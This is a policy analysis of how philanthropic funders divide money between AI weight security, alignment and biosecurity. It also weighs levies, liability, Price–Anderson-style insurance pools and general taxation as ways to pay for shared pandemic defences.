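A foundation that works on both chip security and vaccines can move money from one to the other with a single decision, while Congress would have to change its subcommittees' allocations. The foundation's next $1 million could go to engineers writing security standards, researchers studying deceptive models or scientists looking for new pathogens. Philanthropic funders therefore fit the single-sum view better than most payers do. But money withheld from security does not always go to the other causes, and funders rarely pay for weight security itself.

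### What the funders give

The biggest philanthropic funder in these fields is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's latest figures are in its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which appeared after August 2026.

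| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Coefficient does not report its security spending separately, and the figure does not appear to be public. Its technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If the $351 million includes that, about $194 million was left for security and field-building (training people and starting organisations). The largest AI grants Coefficient has recently described were for other things, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

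One executive leads both the AI and the biosecurity grantmaking, so moving money between them would need no outside approval. Both programmes more than doubled in 2025, so AI did not grow by shrinking biosecurity. But biosecurity might have grown faster if AI had grown less.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) holds little money of its own. It organises applications and assessors to help wealthy donors decide where to give. In its main round for 2026, it expected donors to distribute $63.64 million. The money came from Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, so SFF and Coefficient share a major donor.

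| Recipient | Work | SFF grant, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security Level 5 | Standards for SL5 | $439,000 |
| TamperSec | Hardware to protect weights and verify how chips are used | $598,000 |
| SecureBio | Biosecurity | $927,000 |
| SecureDNA | Screening of DNA orders | $692,000 |

Security Level 5 and TamperSec together received 1.6% of the round, and the two biosecurity groups received 2.5%. Most of the rest went to alignment research, AI policy and training.

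The donors could have funded Security Level 5 in 2026 without cutting SecureDNA's grant, so the cut is not good evidence of crowding out. SecureDNA's grant fell by $808,000, from $1.5 million in 2025, in the same round that gave Security Level 5 $439,000. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that the 2025 round distributed $34.92 million, and the donors had nearly $29 million more to give in 2026. The assessors, who change from round to round, may have thought less of SecureDNA's application, or SecureDNA may have needed less.

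### How they divide it

Coefficient tries to equalise marginal returns, so that the last dollar it gives to each cause does about as much good. Under this rule, if an extra dollar would do more good in biosecurity than in AI security, Coefficient should move money from AI security to biosecurity until the difference disappears. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says it has applied the rule within causes and "sometimes across" them.

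Under this rule, a new security grant displaces the least promising grant that Coefficient would otherwise have made. That grant could be for an alignment project, a training course or a weaker security project. A foundation's crowding-out rate can therefore be well below 100%, even when its total budget is fixed, because some of the displaced money would have gone to security anyway.

Berger wrote in March 2026 that Coefficient still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". But nearly all its funds had larger budgets than the year before, and he wanted staff to spend less time on marginal tradeoffs and more on ambitious projects. Larger budgets make the choice easier but don't remove it, because Coefficient still expects to turn down good proposals. Funding a security grant can therefore mean rejecting a good proposal for other safety work, or the reverse.

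The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) sets some budgets before it sees the applications. For 2026, it planned $10–20 million for general applications and $2–4 million each for freedom projects and fairness projects. It ran separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, each with its own assessors. Climate groups therefore did not compete with security groups for money, but alignment, biosecurity and security applicants all entered the main round, where the same assessors compared them.

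Even the main round's total was not fixed. SFF had estimated $14–28 million, less than half of what it eventually recommended. Its original announcement named only Tallinn as a donor, so Moskovitz's money probably explains much of the increase. An assessor who recommended a security group that autumn had much more money to allocate than the fund had planned. However, Moskovitz might otherwise have given his share to similar work through Coefficient.

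### What keeps the money from moving

Some money is unavailable because a funder has already promised it to another programme. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, announced that Coefficient's board had agreed in December 2025 to set aside $175 million of 2026 funding for it. Cancelling an AI security grant in 2026 would not have added to that sum. Coefficient has not published how firmly it fixes the division of money between AI and biosecurity.

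Donors can also restrict what a recipient does with a gift. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian non-profit, has received both unrestricted and restricted money. In 2024, Tallinn gave it $400,000 through SFF for general support, which it could spend on any of its work. In August 2026, IST announced $875,000 for studying how to govern AI systems that improve themselves, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety funder. The announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), describes this grant as the anchor of that one research programme. IST presumably could not spend it on SL5 work, even if its managers thought that more urgent.

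An unrestricted gift lets the recipient choose what to spend it on. Open Philanthropy's gifts, along with other donations and RAND's own income, helped pay for the 2025 RAND report by Mitch and colleagues on governing AI security. RAND could choose which research to spend the gifts on, and the centre that produced the report studies biological threats as well as emerging technologies. So RAND's managers made the tradeoff rather than Open Philanthropy, and they could have spent the same money on a report about pandemics.

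Coefficient now says that its main constraint is staff time. Somebody has to find each project, judge it and stay in touch with the people running it, and an expert in alignment may be a poor judge of secure chips. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff say they closed one call for proposals to spend more time looking for people to fill important gaps. They would have preferred to do both. One activity crowded out the other because staff time was limited, rather than money, although both were part of the AI programme.

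When staff time is the constraint, the size of a grant is a poor guide to what it displaces. In a hypothetical case, a specialist needs three months to recruit a founder for a security organisation and give it $1 million, but could renew $20 million of alignment grants in the same time. The $1 million grant then delays $20 million of alignment work, unless a colleague can handle the renewals. Real grants also differ in how much effort they take per dollar. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety only 12 days after the first conversation, while Berger says that helping to create a new organisation takes far more work per dollar at the beginning. He also expects that work to be worthwhile later, because the new organisation can absorb more money.

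A shortage of good applicants can also limit spending. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient says that most activities that would make advanced AI go better have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders do not receive promising applications. It lists information security for AI developers as one of these gaps. If nobody competent applies to fill it, Coefficient can't spend the money there, however highly it values the work.

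This seems to conflict with SFF's experience. After its 2025 round, SFF published a list of further grants that its assessors recommended but Tallinn had not funded. The most likely explanation is that established fields have more applicants than newer ones. If so, money that Coefficient fails to spend on security could still be useful in alignment. But Coefficient will probably fund a new security team that meets its standards, since Berger says that many of its best grants were "far above our bar" once somebody existed to receive them.

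Coefficient is also preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, some of which could come from AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation. If the money arrives faster than funders can hire, these choices will depend less on dollars and more on staff time.

### What a philanthropic dollar buys

Foundations fund research, standards and training in the hope of changing what companies and governments buy. They do not usually pay for an AI company's guards, firewalls or isolated servers, and they couldn't afford many of them. IFP estimates that a full-scale SL5 data centre would cost tens of billions of dollars, and Coefficient's entire AI budget for 2026 would cover only a small part of that.

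The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote it, wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding that they need it, but does not expect them to adopt every measure immediately. A company that follows the standard might therefore start spending on a building long before it decides to use it at full security.

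The task force wrote the standard as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. The format may also help the standard reach government. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk by Thiergart on the standard at a workshop about AI data centres, next to a talk about a RAND standard for SL3. A workshop talk is far from official adoption, but Mitch and colleagues suggest that a future law could base compulsory security requirements on NIST's standards. In that case, a small grant could affect the spending of every large developer in the country.

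Coefficient was an early funder of MATS, a programme that trains researchers in AI safety and security. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, which now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4–7% of applicants. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, published by MATS, describes a part of the programme in which fellows help with the next version of the SL5 standard and work with developers on cheaper security designs. These fellows take places from alignment researchers if the number of places is fixed, but not if the security mentors allow MATS to admit more people.

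### Who paid for the SL5 Standard

No public source appears to identify who funded the first draft. The task force began in March 2025 as a project inside the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the project's aims, staff and methods, but neither it nor the standard's own account of the task force mentions a donor.

Tallinn's $400,000 gift to IST in 2024 was unrestricted, so it could have helped fund the draft, but he gave it before the task force existed and IST may have spent it on something else. The $439,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz went to Security Level 5, an organisation that Thiergart now runs. Applications for that round closed in April 2026, after the draft was finished, so the grant is more likely to pay for later versions.

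Developers also contributed staff time, which does not appear in any list of grants. The task force had about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from AI companies. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others. If their employers paid these people while they worked on the standard, that pay was partly a contribution to it, and some of their time might otherwise have gone to protecting the companies' own models.

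### A $1 million grant and its effects

Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a group that writes a security standard, and would otherwise have given it to alignment or biosecurity projects. The standard leads AI companies to spend $50 million more on weight security. Without the standard, 5% of that $50 million would have gone to alignment work and the rest to new products or data centres.

The foundation has given up $1 million of other grants, and the companies have given up $2.5 million of alignment work. Other safety spending therefore falls by $3.5 million, but only $1 million of that appears in the foundation's accounts.

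Now suppose the companies were about to spend the $50 million anyway. The grant caused none of that spending, so it displaced none of their alignment work. The foundation has still given up $1 million, and it has gained nothing unless the standard helps the companies use their $50 million better. The grant might also be responsible for only part of the increase.

| What the companies would have spent without the grant | Security spending added by the grant | Alignment work lost at companies | Other grants given up | Total fall in other safety spending |
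|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 million | $2.5 million | $1 million | $3.5 million |
| $40 million | $10 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| $50 million | $0 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

So the grant that displaces the least other safety spending also adds no security spending. A foundation that chose grants only for low displacement would fund security work that was going to happen anyway.

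The result is sensitive to the assumption that 5% of added security spending displaces other safety spending. Once the rate at the companies passes 2%, they lose more alignment work than the foundation gave up in grants. In the earlier example of a reluctant developer with a fixed total of concessions, the rate was about 68% for security beyond what the developer would buy for commercial reasons. At that rate, $50 million of added security would displace $34 million of other safety spending. A standard for SL5 requires security that companies would not buy for profit, so 5% may be too low for some of them. It may also be too high for a company like Anthropic, which seems to have taken most of the engineers for its security work from product teams.

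A foundation could try to make up the loss by giving an extra $2.5 million to alignment researchers elsewhere. But this might not replace the lost work, since outside researchers often can't study a company's unreleased models.

### The argument from neglect

Coefficient chooses causes by how important they are, how much a funder can achieve, and how neglected they are, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. The last criterion seems to count against weight security, because AI companies own the models, would lose money if someone stole them, and have far more cash than any foundation. A funder that leaves security to these companies can help people who have no rich company to support them.

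This argument is strongest for protection within the commercial portion, where a gift would mostly save the developer money. Even a useful donor-funded standard might replace one the industry would have written for itself, as the payment card companies did.

The usual reply is that security against the most capable states has no such backer. Gekker and colleagues argue that these threats "exceed what any single company can address alone". The SL5 Standard assumes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, budgets of up to $1 billion and years to prepare. IST thinks that, without a change of course, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research. Neither IST nor Gekker and colleagues are neutral judges of how neglected the problem is, because IST was raising a task force to prevent that outcome and Gekker and colleagues include people who sell security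 services. But Anthropic's unwillingness to promise even SL4 on its own also suggests that the problem is neglected.

The reply supports a smaller role for philanthropy than it may seem to, because only a government could afford much of the work. A foundation could pay for the cheaper work that comes first, including the three priorities within AI security that the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues rated most cost-effective. An open library of security guidance ranked highest, followed by specifications for testing systems against top attackers and plans for responding to incidents.

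The SL5 Standard also gives a reason to expect more commercial backing in future. It would mainly be used at a company close to automating its own research, where a model's value would come increasingly from the research it does internally. Such a company would have much more to lose from a theft than one selling an ordinary chatbot. But a secure building or a new chip takes years to prepare, so a company that waited until the threat to its profits was obvious could start too late. Philanthropic money might therefore help by starting this work earlier, even if companies would eventually have paid for it.

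One reason for a charity to write the companies' standard, even though they have billions in the bank, is independence. Mitch and colleagues expect an industry-run certification scheme to set more lenient requirements to avoid putting off members, and an outside funder doesn't have that incentive. The SL5 task force has only part of this advantage because it depends on developers' engineers for much of its expertise, though their involvement may make the result more practical.

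A funder that avoided security because it has wealthy backers would have to avoid alignment research and biosecurity for the same reason. AI companies employ alignment researchers as well as security engineers, and ASPR's $3.7 billion budget is more than 20 times what Coefficient had given to biosecurity so far in 2026. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving called efforts to reduce AI's risks, including security, "profoundly underfunded". A particular grant may still be useful if the wealthy backer wouldn't fund the same work. For example, a developer may spend heavily on its own security but have little reason to pay for a specification that its rivals can use for free.

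## Who should pay for defences that protect everyone

No foundation could afford to protect a whole country against pandemics. That protection would limit the damage if someone used a stolen model to make a biological weapon, so AI developers are an obvious group to charge for it. But it would also work against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents unrelated to AI. How to share the cost depends partly on whether a particular defence has paying customers.

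### Four defences and who could buy them

Wastewater monitoring tests sewage for traces of disease so that health officials can notice an outbreak before many people see a doctor. Everyone in the city benefits from the warning and nobody uses it up, so it is a public good. The laboratory could sell its results only to subscribers, but the outbreak would then spread further and might reach the subscribers too.

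A mask is closer to an ordinary purchase. Only one person can wear it, and a supplier can refuse anyone who doesn't pay, so hospitals and employers can buy protective equipment for their own staff. But they have less reason to store millions of extra masks for an emergency that may be decades away, and the price of a mask doesn't reflect the infections it stops its wearer from passing on.

Vaccine capacity means factories and trained staff that can start making a new vaccine quickly. A company can sell each dose, which mainly protects the person who gets it. A government can also pay a yearly fee to reserve part of a factory's output. But people without a reservation also benefit if the outbreak ends sooner, so the fees buyers would pay for their own benefit probably add up to less than the capacity is worth.

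Companies that sell synthetic DNA can easily add the cost of screening orders to their prices. But screening protects the public and gives the customer little in return, so a customer who wants cheap DNA may prefer a seller that doesn't screen.

### Taxpayers

The standard argument for public funding comes from *The pure theory of public expenditure* (Samuelson, 1954), which concluded that a government should keep buying a public good until the last unit costs as much as everyone together would pay for it. Suppose a monitoring site costs $100,000 a year and each of a city's 200,000 residents values it at $1. The site is worth $200,000, so the city should build it, but no resident would pay for it alone. If the city asked for donations, each resident could claim not to value the site and still get the warning.

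Samuelson's paper met strong criticism, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009), though public goods are now in almost every textbook. Few goods fit the theory exactly, because the orthodox definition requires a pure public good to be equally available to everyone, which *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls "highly restrictive". Wastewater monitoring comes closest of the four defences, but a site in Boston still benefits Boston more than Texas.

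Samuelson's argument explains why voluntary payment fails, but not why taxpayers in particular should pay. A law could also require AI developers or airlines to fund the monitoring, and they couldn't avoid paying by pretending not to want it. Using general taxation needs a further reason, such as that much of the risk comes from nature.

### The people who create the risk

Pigou observed in *The Economics of Welfare* that industrialists care about the private return on their operations, not the return to society. He favoured taxes on activities that harm others, so that those who choose them bear the full cost. The polluter-pays principle in environmental policy is a related rule. On this view, a developer whose model helps an amateur make a dangerous virus is like a factory that pollutes a river.

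A Pigouvian tax depends on the expected harm, not on what the government spends to reduce it. Suppose a developer's model adds $50 million a year of expected harm even with its safeguards. The tax would be $50 million whether the government spent $1 billion on monitoring that year or nothing. If better weight security cut the expected harm to $30 million, the developer would save $20 million in tax. A developer that paid a fixed share of the monitoring bill would have no such incentive to improve its security.

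The principle also applies to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses and to farms where new strains of flu can reach people. Nobody is responsible for a virus that jumps from a wild animal to a hiker, so somebody else has to pay for the share of wastewater monitoring, masks and vaccine capacity that protects against such viruses. The principle fits DNA screening better, because screening only addresses risks that people create.

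### The people who benefit

Developers would also owe something under this principle. Strong public defences make a leak less harmful, and Google DeepMind has cited society's ability to adapt as a reason to accept weaker security for some capabilities. If better vaccine capacity let a developer release a model three months earlier, the developer might gain more than its share of the risk suggests.

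Airlines and life insurers would lose heavily in a pandemic, and hospitals benefit directly from equipment for their staff, so governments could identify and charge them fairly easily. Wastewater monitoring benefits nearly everyone, so charging its beneficiaries would look much like a general tax. Charges set strictly by benefit would also be higher for old and ill people, who gain most from the protection, and few governments would want that.

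### The people who can afford it

Ability to pay is a reason for higher taxes on wealthy companies and people in general, but it justifies charging AI developers in particular only when combined with another principle. A $1 billion programme would cost less than 1% of the $131.7 billion that Anthropic held in June 2026, but banks and oil companies could afford it too.

Anthropic's proposed framework for AI safety legislation could help decide which developers to exempt from a levy for shared defences. Anthropic published the framework in June 2026 and gave members of Congress a draft bill based on it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework applies only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion. A levy with the same thresholds would exempt universities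 and start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that released a dangerous model for designing viruses.

### The people who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Under a traditional test in American law, named after the judge Learned Hand, a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A court applying the test has to estimate both amounts. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that the court instead decide only who was best placed to compare the two amounts and act on the result. That person, the "cheapest cost avoider", would pay for the harm and so have a reason to find the best precaution.

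DNA sellers are well placed to stop dangerous orders because they see every order. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make screening compulsory (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). The duty would fall on another industry and make their own products less dangerous, which is a reason to look closely at the request, but Hirschoff and Calabresi's test supports it.

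Not all sellers object. Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA, signed the same letter, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Many sellers already screen voluntarily, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, and a law would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill introduced in January that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers.

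An AI developer is usually the cheapest cost avoider for the theft of its model, because it controls the building, the network and the staff. A natural outbreak may have no cheapest cost avoider. A city's water company can collect sewage samples cheaply, but it cannot stop a virus from emerging, so making it pay for the outbreak would achieve nothing.

### Dividing the bill when AI causes only part of the risk

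Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme of monitoring and vaccine capacity costs $1 billion a year and AI accounts for 20% of the risk it addresses. If AI developers paid in proportion to that share, they would owe $200 million a year. Taxpayers, and perhaps laboratories, would pay the other $800 million.

The result can be very different if developers have to pay for whatever the government would not have spent without AI.

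| What the government would run without AI | Developers' bill for the extra cost | Developers' bill by share of risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same $1 billion programme | $0 | $200 million |
| An $850 million programme | $150 million | $200 million |
| No programme | $1 billion | $200 million |

A 20% share of the risk could decide whether the programme exists at all. Suppose outbreaks would cause $2.25 billion of expected harm a year without the programme, including $450 million because of AI, and the programme halves that harm. It prevents $1.125 billion of harm for $1 billion, so it is worth running. Without AI, it would prevent only $900 million of harm, so the government would not run it.

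Charging developers the full $1 billion in this case would be hard to defend, since $900 million of the harm prevented has nothing to do with AI. The argument for charging them in full could also apply to laboratories. If laboratory accidents made up 15% of the total risk, removing them would reduce the harm prevented to about $956 million, again less than the programme's cost. The government could then charge laboratories $1 billion too, and collect $2 billion for a $1 billion programme.

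A more reasonable range for the developers' contribution is $100 million to $225 million. The public gains from the programme as long as the public pays less than $900 million, so developers need to contribute at least $100 million. The programme prevents $225 million of harm from AI, so developers who paid more than that would be paying for protection against risks that others create. Their $200 million share falls within this range.

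Charging developers a share based on risk prevents them from getting protection free just because other people needed it first. Otherwise, if natural outbreaks alone would justify the whole programme, developers could argue that they owe nothing, even though the programme would also reduce the harm from their products.

The 20% estimate is the weak point. If reasonable estimates ran from 5% to 40%, the bill could be from $50 million to $400 million, and developers would argue for the low end. They might also ask for a credit against the bill because AI helps scientists design vaccines. But a company that sells AI to vaccine makers is already paid for that benefit, so its claim to a credit is weak.

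The share that AI developers pay should differ between defences. DNA synthesis screening addresses only pathogens that people make, while wastewater monitoring also detects natural outbreaks, so AI would probably account for a larger part of the risk that screening addresses. A government would also have to divide the bill among developers. Revenue is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Tests of a model's biological abilities are a better guide, but charging by the results would give developers a reason to make their models look harmless.

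### A levy on developers

The United States used a levy to pay for oil spills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) says the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for the federal response to spills and compensates people for certain damage. Most of its money historically came from a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products, recently 9 cents a barrel. Planetizen's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted* (2018) reports that the tax raised an average of $500 million a year. The government can start cleaning up before anyone proves who caused the spill.

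An AI levy could work in a similar way, with each developer paying a small percentage of its revenue. Even if Anthropic paid the whole $200 million in the example, that would be about 0.6% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The company might raise its prices to recover the money, as refiners and importers usually did with the oil tax, according to Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire*. Followers of Pigou would accept this because they want the price of a risky product to reflect the risk, but people who supported the levy because AI companies are rich would be disappointed.

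WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes bills in Congress that would require audits, ways to shut models down, and methods for tracking AI agents. Anthropic's draft would require testing and regular reviews by outside evaluators. These measures would make developers spend more on their own safety, but none appears to include a levy for public defences.

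Oil companies have often stopped paying because Congress let the tax expire. It lapsed from the end of 1994 until 2006, for two months in early 2018, and for all of 2019. It expired again on 31 December 2025 (IRS, *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration*, 2026).

The fund can survive without the tax because it had built up $9.6 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. It earned $362 million in interest that year, more than the government had recently been spending from it. A biosecurity fund that spent its whole income each year on laboratories and staff would have no such reserve. Congress could build one by collecting the levy for several years before the programme depended on it, but this would delay the protection.

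A large balance doesn't guarantee spending either. The oil fund can release at most $150 million a year automatically, and Congress has to approve anything more in its yearly spending bills. A biosecurity levy with similar rules would raise money outside the usual budget, but most of the spending would still be subject to yearly budget disputes.

Some companies would also avoid the charge. The fund pays to clean up oil of any kind, but in 2011 the Internal Revenue Service decided that the tax did not cover crude from oil sands. According to Argus Media, the fund also covered spills from cargo ships, which did not pay the tax.

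The counterparts in AI are foreign developers and those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A levy on sales within the country could reach a foreign company with paying customers there, much as the oil tax applied to imports, but it would raise nothing from free downloads. The government could charge cloud companies that rent out computers to run these models, but not people who run them at home. Free models are therefore a reason to pair any levy with defences that work whatever model an attacker uses.

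### Liability and compulsory insurance

A levy can pay for defences before an outbreak, while liability makes a developer pay for harm afterwards, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. In the worked example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a theft costs the developer $2 billion and everyone together $20 billion. If the developer were liable for all of it, profit alone would lead it to spend $532 million on weight security instead of $100 million. Without liability, the extra spending would need a subsidy or a developer that cared about outsiders.

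Liability gives a developer enough reason to protect the public only if the developer can pay for the harm it causes. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the public's expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the company's is at most $1 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. It would therefore buy too little protection even if a court were certain to hold it responsible.

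The American nuclear industry deals with part of this problem through a shared insurance pool, which Congress created in the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for one accident at a large reactor.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Up to $158.0 million from each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
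| A possible 5% surcharge on those payments | About $0.75 billion |
| Total | About $16.3 billion |

US reactor owners pay most of the money for accident compensation only after an accident. Their private insurance premiums average about $1.5 million per site each year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. US law limits the later payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. A similar scheme for AI would provide for compensating victims but raise little money for wastewater monitoring or spare vaccine factories.

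An AI liability law modelled on the Price–Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the US, could give developers more reason to secure their model weights. Price–Anderson covers incidents caused by theft or sabotage, and reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. A similar AI law would make a developer pay for what thieves did with its model. Reactor owners also share the cost of one another's accidents. The same arrangement would give rival AI developers a financial reason to care about each other's security, which they largely lack now.

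However, AI has far fewer large developers than the nuclear industry has reactors, so fewer companies could contribute to a shared pool. If five developers each promised $10 billion, the pool would total $50 billion, while a severe pandemic can cost trillions. Private insurers might not add much to this. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that they are still deciding how far to cover AI risks, and if nobody would sell the insurance, a law requiring it could amount to a ban on the activity it covered.

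Price–Anderson caps the industry's liability at the size of the pool and leaves Congress to decide whether to pay for anything more. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The agency calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the pool pays victims more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would. This has not been tested for claims above $500 million. The largest set of claims so far, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, cost about $71 million.

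A cap on AI liability would also weaken the incentive to protect weights. In the worked example, capping the developer's total loss at $8 billion would cut its security spending from $532 million to $300 million.

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 shows why a company's own wealth matters. BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion, but the oil fund can now spend at most $1.5 billion on a single spill. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt and left most of the damage unpaid for.

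An engineered virus is also much harder to trace than an oil spill or a radiation leak. An attacker might use two AI models and a textbook, and investigators might never establish whether the outbreak was deliberate. Suppose AI caused one in five outbreaks of uncertain origin. If courts required a probability above 50%, they would reject every claim because the chance in each case was only 20%, and developers would pay nothing for the fifth of the harm that AI caused.

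A law could make them pay 20% of the damages in every such case. Over many outbreaks the total would be about right, but pandemics are too rare for the errors to even out, and a single wrong 20% bill could ruin a company. A levy is better suited to harm that nobody can trace. Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, uses taxes this way when the government can't find the party responsible for a contaminated site or that party can't do the clean-up, according to The Tax Adviser.

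The standard of liability matters too. In September 2026, US senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). If a careful developer owes nothing for the harm that remains, it can ignore that harm when deciding how many powerful models to release. Under strict liability, it has to pay for that harm even if it was careful, so it has to count it as a cost.

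Some legislators want to go further. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. A week later, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). Under either proposal, a company's assets would still limit how much it could pay in damages.

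### Conditions on licences and contracts

A government can also make safety a condition of its money or permission. A new American policy on DNA screening covers federally funded science, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress should extend it to other buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends making screening a condition of federal purchasing. She adds that rules for access to the American market could encourage foreign sellers to screen without an international treaty.

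For AI developers, the closest proposal is the Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026. WLRN reports that it would let a Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess AI companies, with requirements that depend on a company's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threat of suspension could push a developer to buy more weight security than it would for profit alone, and the company and its customers would pay for it.

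Conditions work best for precautions that a company can build into its own product or premises, and they are a poor way to fund wastewater monitoring. The Pentagon could require its AI suppliers to contribute to a monitoring fund, but only government suppliers would pay this levy, and they would probably add it to the price of their contracts. Taxpayers would then pay for the monitoring anyway, through the defence budget.

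### General taxation

$1 billion a year is about $3 per American. General taxation can raise this without anyone having to determine whether a virus came from an animal, a laboratory or a terrorist using AI. It also covers beneficiaries who would be hard to charge any other way. It is therefore the natural way to fund most wastewater monitoring and vaccine capacity, as well as emergency stocks of masks beyond what hospitals would buy.

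Its main drawback is that developers would pay the same whether their models made an attack more or less likely. Mixed funding can partly correct this if taxpayers pay for defence against natural risks and developers pay a share for the risks from AI. Britain is trying a voluntary version in its AI Biosecurity Lab, which combines £100 million of public money with company commitments, mostly credits for using AI models, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*.

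If developers must pay a levy on top of public funding, the government might cut its own contribution. Suppose it already spends $800 million on biosecurity and the levy raises another $200 million. If the government then cuts its own spending to $600 million, the total remains $800 million, with developers paying $200 million that taxpayers used to pay. That might be fair if taxpayers had been covering the share attributable to AI, but it would not give anyone more protection.

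Legislators could pass a rule that releases the levy money only if ordinary spending stays at $800 million. But they could repeal the rule later, and it would be hard to apply if the government had already planned a cut. A stronger safeguard might be to spend the levy on something separate and easy to observe, such as monitoring at airports that have none.

Superfund suggests that relying on a levy for too much is risky. Its taxes lapsed for many years, and its funding began to decline during that period, in fiscal year 1999, though the lapse may not fully explain the decline. Congress revived the petroleum tax in 2022 and expected it to add $11.7 billion over ten years. *Lankford backs bill that would cut oil tax for Superfund cleanup* (Bennett-Steele, 2026) reports that several members of Congress proposed repealing the tax in February 2026 to lower fuel prices. AI companies would have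 the same reason to lobby against a levy, and lowering AI prices might be as popular a cause as lowering fuel prices.

### Whether a levy would reduce alignment work

A levy would take money from companies that employ many alignment researchers, so it could weaken one defence to pay for another. If a developer set a fixed safety budget and counted the levy towards it, a $200 million bill could displace up to $200 million of other safety measures. If the developer treated the levy like any other tax, the money would come mostly from profits or expansion. Gan's hypothetical developer gives 5% of its computing power to safety research. If safety research bore the same share of a $200 million spending cut, it would lose $10 million.

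The smaller figure is more plausible for a developer as rich as Anthropic. When Anthropic improved its security in 2026, it had plenty of cash but had to borrow engineers from other teams and delay training. A levy takes no engineers or computing power. A smaller developer short of cash might cut alignment research more readily, which is another reason to exempt companies below a certain size.

The levy's political effects could be larger than its financial ones. A company might tell its employees and regulators that it had already paid for safety, and then resist their demands for more alignment testing. There is little evidence on how often this would happen, but legislators could reduce the risk by keeping testing requirements separate from the levy.

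Liability could discourage some research, because a developer that studies how its model might deceive people or help to make a weapon creates records that an injured person could use in court. Its lawyers might prefer that it not run the study. Compulsory testing would help, because a developer could no longer avoid creating such records by choosing not to test.

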